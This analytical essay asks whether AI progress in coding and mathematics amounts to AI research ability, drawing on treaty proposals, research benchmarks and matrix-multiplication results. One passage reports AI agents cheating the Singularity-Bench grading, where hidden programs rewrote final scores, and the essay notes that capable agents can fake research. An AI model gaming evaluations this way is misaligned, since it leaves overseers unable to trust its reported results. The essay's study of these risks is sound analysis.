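# Do coding and mathematics gains in AI amount to gains in AI research ability?

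## The distinction between narrow skills and AI research ability, and the objection to it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and would leave human intelligence far behind. For decades it remained a subject for futurists, but Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that AI's recently acquired abilities, especially in programming and mathematics, have made it plausible. AI companies have begun to pursue it. Some people who fear the result want to prohibit AI that does AI research while keeping AI for narrower uses. This is difficult because AI research itself involves a lot of programming and a fair amount of mathematics.

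*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a self-improvement loop that can run through AI systems, people, automated tests and computing hardware together, so long as each round of improvement adds to the capacity for the next. No single program has to rewrite its own code. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that such loops already exist on a loose reading, though people still take part in them. Conitzer tried a small version as an ordinary user, asking an AI system in one undetailed prompt to train a language model from scratch. The system did so without further help, then tested improvements when asked. The new model was poor, which is unsurprising given how little computing power an ordinary user gets. The trial is decent evidence that AI can carry out many of the steps by itself, but it tells us very little about whether AI can find the ideas that would make its successor better.

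A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts during training. In pretraining, the computer adjusts them until the model predicts a huge body of text well. Post-training follows, and much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works best on checkable tasks, which a computer can score quickly and automatically. Code with tests and formal proofs are checkable, but research plans usually aren't.

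An agent is a model that acts over many steps, for instance by editing files, running programs and reading the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's move from chatbots, which wrote short snippets of code that people copied into text editors, to agents that write and edit whole files. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Some benchmarks test research directly, such as PaperBench, RE-Bench and MLE-bench, all listed in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Experiment compute is the computing power available for testing research ideas, typically by training models and comparing them. AI research ability is how well an AI system can do all the work that produces better AI systems, from choosing ideas to running experiments and interpreting the results.

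People want to prohibit AI research ability in particular mostly because of how fast it could advance AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI systems doing AI research could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years, while nobody yet knows how to make such AI safe. Anthropic, which builds these systems, also acknowledges that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of people losing control. A Common Dreams opinion article reports, from an interview study its writer co-authored, that 20 of 25 AI researchers named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, though 25 interviews are not a survey of the field. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*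 found Anthropic's warning unconvincing, and *From AGI to ASI* leaves open that self-improvement could stall because good feedback and evaluation cannot grow fast enough.

### What the proposals forbid and permit

The most detailed text comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every cognitive task, would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with methods like today's. The book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its Article VIII designates five kinds of work as Restricted Research:

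- improvements to the methods used to create frontier models (the most capable models of the day) that would raise their capabilities or make AI development, deployment or use more efficient;
- methods for training across scattered sites or on consumer hardware;
- research into kinds of AI other than machine learning;
- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

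The treaty defines the first category broadly. It includes model architectures, optimizers (the procedures that adjust parameters), the selection and generation of training data, and training algorithms, including those for post-training. It excludes techniques that do not change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting (wording requests to a model). An international agency would sort restricted research into Controlled work, which governments monitor, and Banned work, which they prevent. The agency would also set the boundaries.

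Article VIII restricts research activity. It does not mention programming or mathematics, or distinguish between human researchers and AI systems. On a plain reading, a coding assistant would be taking part in restricted research if it wrote a better optimizer for a frontier model, but not if it built an online shop.

Another article bans any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and any post-training run above 10²³, and it requires advance reports of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The agency's council could authorize exceptions, but the draft's examples are self-driving vehicles and medical technology, not coding. The treaty would therefore also limit improvements in AI programming skill. People could keep using their current coding assistants, but a developer who wanted to train a much better one would run into the caps, and a new method for training it would probably count as restricted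 research.

The drafters restrict research as well as training because better algorithms weaken a cap on computing power. *Why a research ban?*, on the same website, says that a single paper in 2017 set off the wave of language models by describing a more practical algorithm. Scher and colleagues, who make a similar proposal, report that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year, and that the 2017 design, the transformer, accounted for a 7.2-fold saving by itself. If the threefold trend held for four years, a training run at the treaty's limit would reach a level of capability that takes about eighty times as much computation today. Scher and colleagues still want the research restrictions to be "as narrow as possible", with room for safe, application-specific AI.

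The physicist Anthony Aguirre goes further in allowing useful AI. His essay *Keep the Future Human* would bar only systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. It calls the remaining systems Tool AI, which people can control. The chapter *Engineering the future* includes in this class narrow but superhuman systems, and general systems that stay passive or no better than human. The essay lists advanced coding assistants among its examples of Tool AI, and it calls for a national effort to rewrite existing software in verifiably secure form using AI tools. Aguirre also hopes for AI that can prove properties of complex programs. These are demanding tasks in programming and mathematics, so a government that funded them would be paying for the skills at issue.

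The essay's limits on computation are also looser. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre proposes a starting cap of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the treaty's. He adds in a note to that chapter that it would be wise to forbid AI that can "autonomously self-improve". The chapter doesn't explain how a regulator would tell such a system from a very good coding assistant. Aguirre does recognize a similar difficulty, conceding in a footnote that pushing hard on autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to raise the other two.

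The campaign group ControlAI proposes policies aimed at superintelligence and what it calls precursor technologies in *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. Andrea Miotti presented the plan on the Future of Life Institute Podcast and discussed both the benefits of narrow AI and the case against self-improving AI. One of the plan's conditions is "No AIs improving other AIs". Read literally, this would rule out using a coding assistant to speed up the training of another model.

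When the plan appeared online, a reader complained that the condition would be either too unpopular to adopt or, in a milder form, too weak to be useful. A reply on the plan's behalf said the rule applied only to "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimization, and so left most ordinary software alone. A reader then asked whether this covered nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT, since training finds a model's parameters by optimization. It seems to. The definition separates trained models from hand-written programs, but it doesn't distinguish a model that helps with a spreadsheet from one that helps with AI research. No one in the exchange mentioned coding assistants, although they are the obvious hard case.

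Other proposals do not use the distinction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. Sanders and Casar mention neither coding nor AI research in their summary of the bill, so an objection about the overlap between the two barely applies to it.

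### The objection

Nobody appears to have published the objection in full, though parts of it are in print. Eric Drexler supplied an early one in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler argued that the tasks AI can automate include the tasks that make up AI research, so that recursive improvement needs no self-modifying agent, only good enough automation of ordinary technical work. Conitzer's list of enabling abilities supplies another, and the reader who found *A Narrow Path* either too unpopular or too weak had the shape of the dilemma. Assembled, the argument runs like this:

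1. The restriction lets AI go on improving at programming and mathematics.
2. Programming and mathematics are much of what AI research consists of.
3. So an AI system that improves at programming and mathematics improves at AI research.
4. A restriction cannot hold back an ability while permitting the improvements that produce it.
5. Therefore a restriction that frees the narrow skills and prohibits AI research ability cannot work.

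The opening premise fits Aguirre's proposal well but the draft treaty rather badly, since the treaty's caps would slow progress in coding along with everything else. The argument depends mainly on the inference that better programming and mathematics make for better research, and people who find this obvious may mean any of three different things by it.

The composition claim is that coding and mathematics are parts of AI research, so a model that gets better at them gets better at AI research. The transfer claim is that training on code and mathematics also improves a model's other research skills, such as choosing experiments or reading unclear results. The acceleration claim is that better coding and mathematics speed up AI research as a whole, whoever does the rest of the work.

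Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. An AI system might write flawless code for every experiment a laboratory wants but be no better than before at deciding which experiments are worth running. Composition would hold, because the system does part of the research better, but transfer would fail. If the laboratory already had more experiments ready than its chips could run, acceleration would fail too, because faster coding would only lengthen the queue. Two recent papers allow for such gaps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a change to one component need not improve a system's general research ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists scarce computing power among the best reasons to doubt an acceleration.

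If people in a laboratory wrote all the code and the AI system only advised on what to try next, coding would not be part of the system's research work, so composition would fail. Years of training on code may still have improved its advice, which would be transfer. That transfer need not bring much acceleration if every experiment takes months to run whatever the advice.

Coding gains can also speed up AI research without amounting to research ability. Suppose that research proper means choosing and interpreting experiments, that programming only supports it, as glass-blowing supports chemistry, and that training on code teaches a model nothing about choosing experiments. Researchers who get their programs in an hour instead of a week may still finish sooner.

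The distinction is less clear in real laboratories than in these cases. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes one way it could blur. AI agents might at first speed up only the kind of progress that benchmarks capture, leaving major breakthroughs and research taste to people. But a narrow system trying to raise a benchmark score might discover something generally useful, such as an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, and narrow progress would then quickly become broad.

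Each claim, if true, creates a different problem for a prohibition. If only composition holds, a regulator has to divide programming by its purpose, allowing code for the online shop but not for the optimizer. That is awkward but familiar, since the law often treats a skill differently depending on its use. Transfer is worse, because if training on permitted tasks raises the prohibited ability, rules about use leave that ability in place and the regulator has to limit the training itself. If acceleration holds, a laboratory could speed up a great deal without having any AI system that counts as a researcher, and a test of what each model can do by itself would miss the speedup.

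The objection also tends to conflate two conclusions. The weak conclusion is that the line between narrow skills and AI research ability is blurred. The treaty's drafters plainly accept this, since they set up a body to interpret the boundary and let the head of the agency move it immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days. The strong conclusion is that no workable line exists. The five steps are not enough to establish this, because they concern only a line drawn between skills. Proponents would also need to show that a line cannot work if it is based on how a model is used, as Anthropic has attempted with a safeguard in Claude Fable 5, on the amount of computation, or on the pace of research, where some companies' safety policies set thresholds.

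One of those lines looks less secure by the proponents' own account. Scher and colleagues designed their agreement to stop AI progress before any system could automate AI research, so it concentrates on training. They accept that limits on training will no longer be enough once a model can substantially automate AI development. Governments would then also have to control inference, the running of trained models, and Scher and colleagues expect those controls to be more invasive.

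## How coding ability does the work of machine learning research

One way to test the composition claim for coding is to follow a small research idea, such as a change to the learning rate, from start to finish and see how much of the work is programming. The learning rate is the size of the step by which the optimizer adjusts a model's parameters. Researchers usually keep it high for most of training and lower it towards the end, following a plan called a schedule. Suppose a researcher suspects that the rate falls too early and wants to hold it high for longer. The idea is realistic, since schedules of this kind were among the winning improvements in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an August 2026 experiment in which the company had AI agents try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible.

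The researcher hopes to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts text. The work goes roughly like this:

| Step | What the researcher does | What it mostly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the idea | Guesses that a longer spell at a high rate will lower the final loss | Machine learning knowledge, and judgement about whether the idea deserves a test |
| Changing the training code | Rewrites the function that sets the rate | Software engineering |
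| Launching runs | Starts the old and new versions on a cluster of chips, several times each | Software engineering |
| Debugging | Fixes crashes, then looks for faults that let a run finish but spoil it | Software engineering for crashes, machine learning knowledge for hidden faults |
| Measuring | Computes the loss on text that the model did not train on | Software engineering and some statistics |
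| Analysing | Works out whether the difference is real and what caused it | Machine learning knowledge and judgement |
| Deciding | Keeps the change, drops it, or pays for a test on a larger model | Judgement |

Four of the seven steps are mostly programming, and the quality of the programming can affect the scientific conclusions. A bug that crashes the run is obvious, but one that makes the new schedule perform slightly worse makes the schedule look like a bad idea. In the August experiment, Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of scaling errors in its own code. A better programmer would have reached a better scientific conclusion, which makes this a direct example of composition.

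Measuring an improvement is hard because two runs of the same program start from different random numbers and end with slightly different losses. Prime Intellect set a target loss of 3.28 but accepted a record only if eight runs averaged below 3.27859, a margin that luck alone would pass about once in a thousand tries. In 42 of roughly 100 runs, the agents also discovered that the chips give slightly different results even when the random numbers are the same, a fact the instructions deliberately left out. This variation is much smaller, so an agent that knew about it could compare two versions with far less computing. The comparison takes little code, but an agent needs some understanding of statistics and hardware to think of it.

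Better programming would not fix every mistake. In an earlier experiment, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents testing a new optimizer sometimes failed to retune the learning rate first, so they gave up on directions that may have deserved more time. One agent, OpenAI's Codex, sometimes stopped runs before the rate had come down. In the example here, stopping that early would lead a researcher to discard a good idea even if the code ran perfectly, because a model kept at a high rate usually looks worse until the rate falls.

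A public contest gives a rough idea of how much each kind of work contributes. In the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* sorts sixteen improvements into machine learning and engineering. By its rough estimates, the ten machine learning ideas saved about 19 seconds and the six engineering improvements, such as loading data while the chips are busy, saved about 9. So nearly a third of the gain came from engineering alone, and people also had to code the machine learning ideas before they could time them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, also points out that the Muon optimizer went from the speedrun into frontier-scale models such as GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

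### AutoResearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, automated most of this cycle on a small scale. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, gave a coding agent a small but real training setup and let it experiment overnight. The setup has three important files. One prepares the data and computes the score, and nobody changes it. Another contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. The last is a page of plain-text instructions, which the human writes. The agent then repeats a short loop:

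1. It edits the training file.
2. It trains the model for exactly five minutes on a single chip.
3. It checks the loss on text that the model did not train on.
4. It keeps the edit if the loss fell and discards it otherwise.

Every run lasts five minutes, which allows about twelve experiments an hour. Faster code fits more training into each run, so a purely technical speedup also counts as progress. Either good engineering or good machine learning therefore improves the score, and the agent does not need to distinguish between them.

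*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, which trained 11% faster. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, tried the same method on a model for company data and reported a 19% improvement after 37 experiments. Karpathy's result is more informative because the changes also worked on a larger model than the tiny one they were found on.

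Critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, methods that AI companies have used for years to search automatically for good model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker, because a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from its previous experiments. Another critic objected in an online discussion that most of the changes the agent found were to settings such as batch size or learning rate, which a conventional search would have found sooner. Karpathy answered with a later round, in which the agent wrote new architectural features and cut the time to train a model as good as GPT-2 from 1.8 hours to 1.65.

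Both sides are partly right. A conventional search over settings would not have written those features. But Karpathy had told the agent to look for inspiration in the code of the nanoGPT speedrun. The two features he named, a "smear gate" and a "backout" connection, correspond to improvements already on the speedrun's list, so the agent had adapted known ideas to a new codebase. Human researchers routinely do this and it is useful, but it is closer to skilled programming than to invention.

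The human supplied the question, the data, the score, the time limit, working code to start from, a hint about where to look, and the decision to try the results on a larger model. The agent chose what to try and did everything from changing the code to keeping or discarding the change. Deciding whether to keep a change took little judgement, since the rule was to keep whatever lowered the loss.

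Karpathy expects every frontier laboratory to do the same at scale. The training file had only 630 lines, and Kahn notes that a frontier laboratory's training code is orders of magnitude larger. Karpathy called the remaining work "just engineering". If he is right, the main obstacle to automating this kind of research is a programming problem that better coding agents would solve.

Prime Intellect's two experiments are the best public test of how far the method goes. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found that models had trouble re-implementing known speedrun improvements even with detailed hints. By May 2026, two agents had beaten the human record on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds, after about two weeks and roughly 10,000 runs. The better one needed 2,930 steps, against the human record of 2,990. But Prime Intellect's staff intervened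 about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, and the agents kept borrowing from new human records. When the company required every idea to be new, the agents could not improve on the baseline.

In the August experiment, the company tested 18 models without internet access. They started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, when the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 closed only 8%. GPT-5.5 had reached 2,950 steps in May, when it could read what people had done and had much longer to work. None of the models found a fundamentally new method.

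The models' results differed widely, even though nearly all of them came up with the same winning ideas. According to Prime Intellect, the better models ran their experiments better. They retested borderline results, went back to failed ideas after the recipe had changed, and removed components that no longer helped. Some of this is programming, since an agent with good tools for launching and comparing runs can retest more, and the rest is judging how far to trust a noisy result.

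### Coding agents inside AI companies

AI companies have much larger research programmes than Karpathy's, and two have published figures on what their agents do in them. Both companies sell these agents, and outsiders can't check most of the figures. In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Anthropic divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering, which covers writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training, and research, which covers choosing experiments and interpreting them. Coding is engineering under this division, but it still counts under the broader definition of AI research ability because it is part of the work that produces better AI systems.

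By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. But that share covers all of the company's software, not just its research code. In April, for instance, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years, but the fixes probably did more for customers than for research.

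The company's other figures come closer to the research cycle. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. In SWE-bench, a model gets a bug report from a real software project and must write a fix that passes the project's tests. Scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Rerunning somebody else's paper is mostly a matter of getting unfamiliar code to work, though it sounds more like research than fixing bugs does.

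Anthropic also gives each new model the same small experiment, in which it must make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against expecting a 52-times speedup in real training, since the result depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The comparison with people is still fair because everyone starts from the same code, and Claude is already well beyond a skilled researcher at this one well-specified kind of experiment.

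Debugging has improved too. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little written context. Claude tested one setting after another, found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two or three days. This counts as research work here because researchers can't do research while their training jobs keep crashing, even though the fix required no theory of machine learning.

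In the most ambitious of Anthropic's examples, the agents worked on a whole research problem, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, which is a serious weakness, since a method that works only in the test setting hasn't solved the problem. Still, the agents did much more than programming, even if they needed a score to aim at.

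The Information reports that OpenAI also concentrated on coding, partly because it could help to automate researchers' tasks, such as solving mathematical problems and running experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how much the company's coding agents help and where they still do badly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates. Among research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that some researchers' use of the agents costs up to $23,000 a day.

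OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a trained model for its users. Writing serving code is almost pure software engineering, while monitoring involves less programming and more reading of charts and logs. Difficulty may explain part of the gap, because serving code has to be very fast as well as correct. Even so, the results count against treating coding as a single skill, since a model's general reputation as a good programmer would have been a poor guide to which of these tasks it could do.

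### Benchmarks of machine learning engineering

Most benchmarks of AI research assume, as *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) does, that an agent works through code, so an agent that can't program will fail them however good its ideas are. The benchmarks differ mainly in how much they leave to the agent. MLE-bench consists of automatically graded machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle. METR's RE-Bench has seven research-engineering problems, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). In a typical problem, the agent has to improve a given machine learning system within a time limit. PaperBench requires agents to replicate whole research papers from scratch, according to *SEAR* (2026).

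Newer benchmarks give agents less help or cover more of the work of machine learning research. AIRS-Bench takes 20 tasks from recent papers and provides no starting code. FML-Bench has 18 tasks in ten areas of machine learning. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) used FML-Bench to compare seven agents, including AutoResearch, and found that the leading agents finished too close together to rank with much confidence.

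The broadest recent test is from November 2026. Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Singularity-Bench*, set six tasks that run from training a language model to managing a cluster of chips. Agents get simple starting code, between four and twelve hours, and no internet access. The researchers compare each result with established human-built software or a published recipe on the same hardware. These are the scores of the two best agents, with the number of agents out of eleven that beat the human-built version:

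| Task | Human-built version | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Agents ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a model (perplexity, lower is better) | 14.17 | 12.77 | 13.33 | 4 |
| Mid-training, before a fixed round of reinforcement learning (accuracy) | 0.175 | 0.319 | 0.178 | 3 |
| Post-training a coding agent (share of tasks solved) | 0.539 | 0.533 | 0.530 | 0 |
| Building an inference engine (simulated dollars per chip-hour) | 8.18 | 11.52 | 9.70 | 2 |
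| Building a harness, the program that lets a model act as a coding agent (mean score) | 0.438 | 0.468 | 0.309 | 1 |
| Managing a cluster that serves 28 models (speed and completion) | 0.460 | 0.510 | 0.392 | 2 |

Zhou and colleagues divide each score by the human-built version's score, inverting the ratio for perplexity, and average the results, so a score of 1 means parity. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1.25 and GPT-6.1 Sol 0.97, while the ten agents other than Opus 5.5 averaged 0.60. These scores don't fully support Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that Opus 5.5 may have the skills to take over AI development. More than half of its margin above 1 comes from the mid-training task. The human-built versions are also general-purpose software and published recipes, whereas the agents could tailor everything to one test. A team of engineers with the same twelve hours and the same narrow goal might have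 beaten those versions too. The results do show that one agent can build working systems at every stage of the process, starting from very little, which is much more than editing 630 lines.

In this benchmark, building an inference engine, a harness or a cluster manager is difficult systems programming, and a strong engineer with no interest in how models learn could do much of it. Mid-training takes more than general programming, because the agent has to choose what to train on from a huge stock of text without seeing the tests that will follow. Five of the eleven agents did worse than a naive recipe that used every dataset equally, and four left the model worse after twelve hours of work than if they had skipped mid-training. The five agents' code ran well enough to produce a model, but they chose badly what to train it on or how long to train, and they trained on far less text than the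 other agents.

In a general programming benchmark such as SWE-bench, a fix either passes the tests or fails. Research engineering usually produces a score that could always be better, rather than a right answer. Each attempt requires a training run, and randomness makes the result noisy. An agent must decide how much of its time to spend on trial runs and how much on the final one. Real research is harder still than RE-Bench, whose problems METR describes as smaller than real research engineering, with clearer objectives and quicker feedback.

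Plain engineering still helps with the research tasks. In the pre-training task, an agent that writes faster low-level code can train a larger model in the same twelve hours. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, also matters. GLM 5.3 scored 0.66 on the index when it worked through Anthropic's Claude Code and only 0.37 through OpenAI's Codex. Changing the harness changed how well the same model did AI research, though each pairing was evaluated only once, so some of the difference could be luck.

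Grading the tasks also takes substantial programming. Zhou and colleagues had AI agents try to cheat, and the cheats succeeded on all six tasks under a widely used evaluation system. In some cases, hidden programs survived into the grading stage and rewrote the final score. The researchers had to build a stronger system before they could trust their results. Laboratories that hand their experiments to agents have the same problem, because an agent that codes well enough to do the research can also fake it.

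### Coding gains that seem irrelevant to research

Someone who distinguishes narrow skills from research could accept all of this and still say that the objection proves too little, because most programming has nothing to do with training AI. A model could get much better at designing shopping pages or maintaining an insurer's old billing system without learning anything useful to a machine learning researcher, since it would mostly learn about browsers, layouts and insurance rules. If so, a restriction could let AI improve at these things and lose very little.

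The uneven scores make this argument stronger. On Singularity-Bench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash working through Codex beat the human-built cluster manager but failed to produce a valid inference engine. Claude Opus 5 beat the human-built versions at pre-training and mid-training, but its inference engine earned $1.47 per chip-hour, compared with $8.18 for the human-built one. These tasks are much more similar to each other than to building a shopping page. If ability varies this much within AI development, a gain in web design could easily bring no gain in research.

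An agent that is good at building web interfaces helps researchers analyse data, provided that somebody knows what to look for. OpenAI's *From hypothesis to dashboard in an hour* (2026) describes how Aidan McLaughlin, a researcher at the company, used Codex to turn hypotheses about training data into interactive visual displays. According to OpenAI, these revealed hidden signals and led to new training techniques. This is one story from a company advertising its own product, and it doesn't measure how much the techniques helped. It is plausible, though, because researchers need to look at their data and most won't spend a week building a good display for a hunch. Anthropic likewise reports that its staff now use Claude to build exploratory tools that nobody would otherwise have made.

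Old business software is a better example, since no laboratory needs help with an insurer's billing rules. The closest documented case is in science. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* describes agents that modernise ageing research software in genomics and other fields, much of which a small academic team first wrote to accompany a paper. Most of the work is understanding a program that other people wrote and changing it without breaking it. Frontier laboratories need the same skill, because their training code is enormous and many people have worked on it. The upgrade that crashed Anthropic's training jobs was this kind of maintenance problem. In this respect, maintaining an old billing system is better practice for work at a frontier laboratory than editing Karpathy's single short file.

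The composition claim is true of programming in general, but not every gain in programming is a gain in research. Knowing more about insurance rules, obsolete languages or page design adds almost nothing to a model's research ability. Getting better at finding faults in large, unfamiliar programs helps a great deal, and a model that improves at maintaining business software will probably improve at this too.

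## How mathematical ability contributes to machine learning research

The composition claim is harder to test for mathematics, because mathematics has no obvious place in researchers' daily work. The learning-rate example required a lot of programming, a little statistics, and no proofs. Greater mathematical ability could still improve AI research by producing faster algorithms for the computations inside training, a theory that predicts which training methods will work, or better everyday reasoning about the numbers in an experiment.

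### Faster algorithms for the computations inside training

Training a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, because the answer has n² entries and each is a sum of n products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about n^2.807. By 2024 mathematicians had lowered the exponent to about 2.371, and many expected that it could be brought arbitrarily close to 2.

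*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes two AI-generated papers from OpenAI that together put the exponent of matrix multiplication at 9/4, or 2.25. The first, from October 2026, showed that methods can reach 9/4. Several outside researchers have since proved this in their own ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) spells out an algorithm. The second, from 24 November, presents a proof that no method can do better, and OpenAI says that it has formalized the result in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The proof assumes that some method beats 9/4 and uses that method to repeatedly compress a kind of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the network would be smaller than another theorem allows, so the assumption must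 be false.

Take n = 16,384, which is the width of Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta. If the power of n were the whole cost, the methods would compare like this:

| Exponent | Operations | Saving over the ordinary method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (ordinary method) | 4.4 trillion | none |
| 2.807 (Strassen, 1969) | 680 billion | 6.5-fold |
| 2.371 (best known in 2024) | 9.8 billion | 448-fold |
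| 2.25 (OpenAI, 2026) | 3.0 billion | 1,448-fold |

At this size, the new exponent gives a theoretical 1,448-fold saving, only about three times the theoretical 448-fold saving from the 2024 methods. A real 1,448-fold saving would transform AI research, but AI companies still train their models with the ordinary method despite the 2024 results.

The exponent leaves out the constant factor, a fixed number that multiplies the operation count, so a method that takes 10 × n^2.25 operations has the same exponent as one that takes a million times n^2.25. The 1,448-fold figure holds only if the new method and the ordinary one have equal constants. If the new method's constant were 1,448 times larger, the two would take the same number of operations at n = 16,384. If it were a million times larger, the new method would take fewer operations only for matrices more than about 100 million numbers wide,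 and each matrix of that size would fill about 20 petabytes of storage. Methods with very low exponents have typically had enormous constants.

Memory traffic would remove most of the gain even if the constants were equal. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 990 trillion low-precision operations a second and move about 3.35 trillion bytes a second to and from its main memory. In this example, the ordinary method needs 4.4 trillion multiplications and about as many additions, which take at least 9 milliseconds. Reading the two matrices and writing the answer takes about half a millisecond. So even if the arithmetic took no time, the job would run only about 18 times faster. In practice the gain would be smaller, because fast methods also produce intermediate results that the chip has to store and fetch again.

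The chip's fastest circuits also can only multiply small blocks of numbers in the ordinary way, so a method that needs many irregular additions would have to do them on much slower circuits. Fast methods tend to magnify rounding errors too, which matters more in AI than in most computing because developers train with low-precision numbers to save time.

Maier concludes that the result would not change practical computing, and apparently nobody has reported using it to train a model. The November paper is about a limit, so it could not speed anything up.

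In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, a language model proposes changes to a program, a computer scores each version automatically, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one important piece of matrix multiplication code 23% faster, which cut the training time of Gemini models by 1%. These figures are consistent if that code took up about a twentieth of the training time. The speedup came from a better way to cut a large multiplication into blocks that suit the chip, not from reducing the number of multiplications.

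The same system also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, instead of the 49 that Strassen's method takes. This result got much more attention from mathematicians than the better blocks did, but Google DeepMind credited the blocks with the savings in training. The useful discovery was closer to engineering than to mathematics, and so is most of what has followed. Karpathy's AutoResearch and Anthropic's test of speeding up training code reward the same kind of work.

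Some mathematics does end up in training code. The Muon optimizer, which spread from the nanoGPT speedrun to frontier models, uses an old method from numerical analysis to even out each update to the parameters. FlashAttention rearranges a central computation in language models so that the chip moves far less data but produces the same result. Both took mathematical skill, but somebody also had to know what was slow or wasteful about training, which isn't necessary for proving an exponent.

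### How much progress has come from theory

A good theory of training would let researchers predict which methods will succeed and skip most of the experiments. Some theory of this kind exists. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and others derived μP, a rule for adjusting the learning rate and other settings as a model gets wider. Researchers can then tune a small model with little compute and reuse the settings on a large one.

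However, most progress has come from trying things. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews many AI researchers, says that deep learning has not needed much new theory in the last fifteen years. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how much better data and better training recipes have helped. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public collection of text and a public training recipe, including the architecture, optimizer and settings. They then trained small models on different combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, while better recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

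The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, people building such collections started with copies of much of the web and trained a separate model to predict which pages were worth keeping. They could test a filter by training a model on the pages it kept, and no step in this work required proving a theorem.

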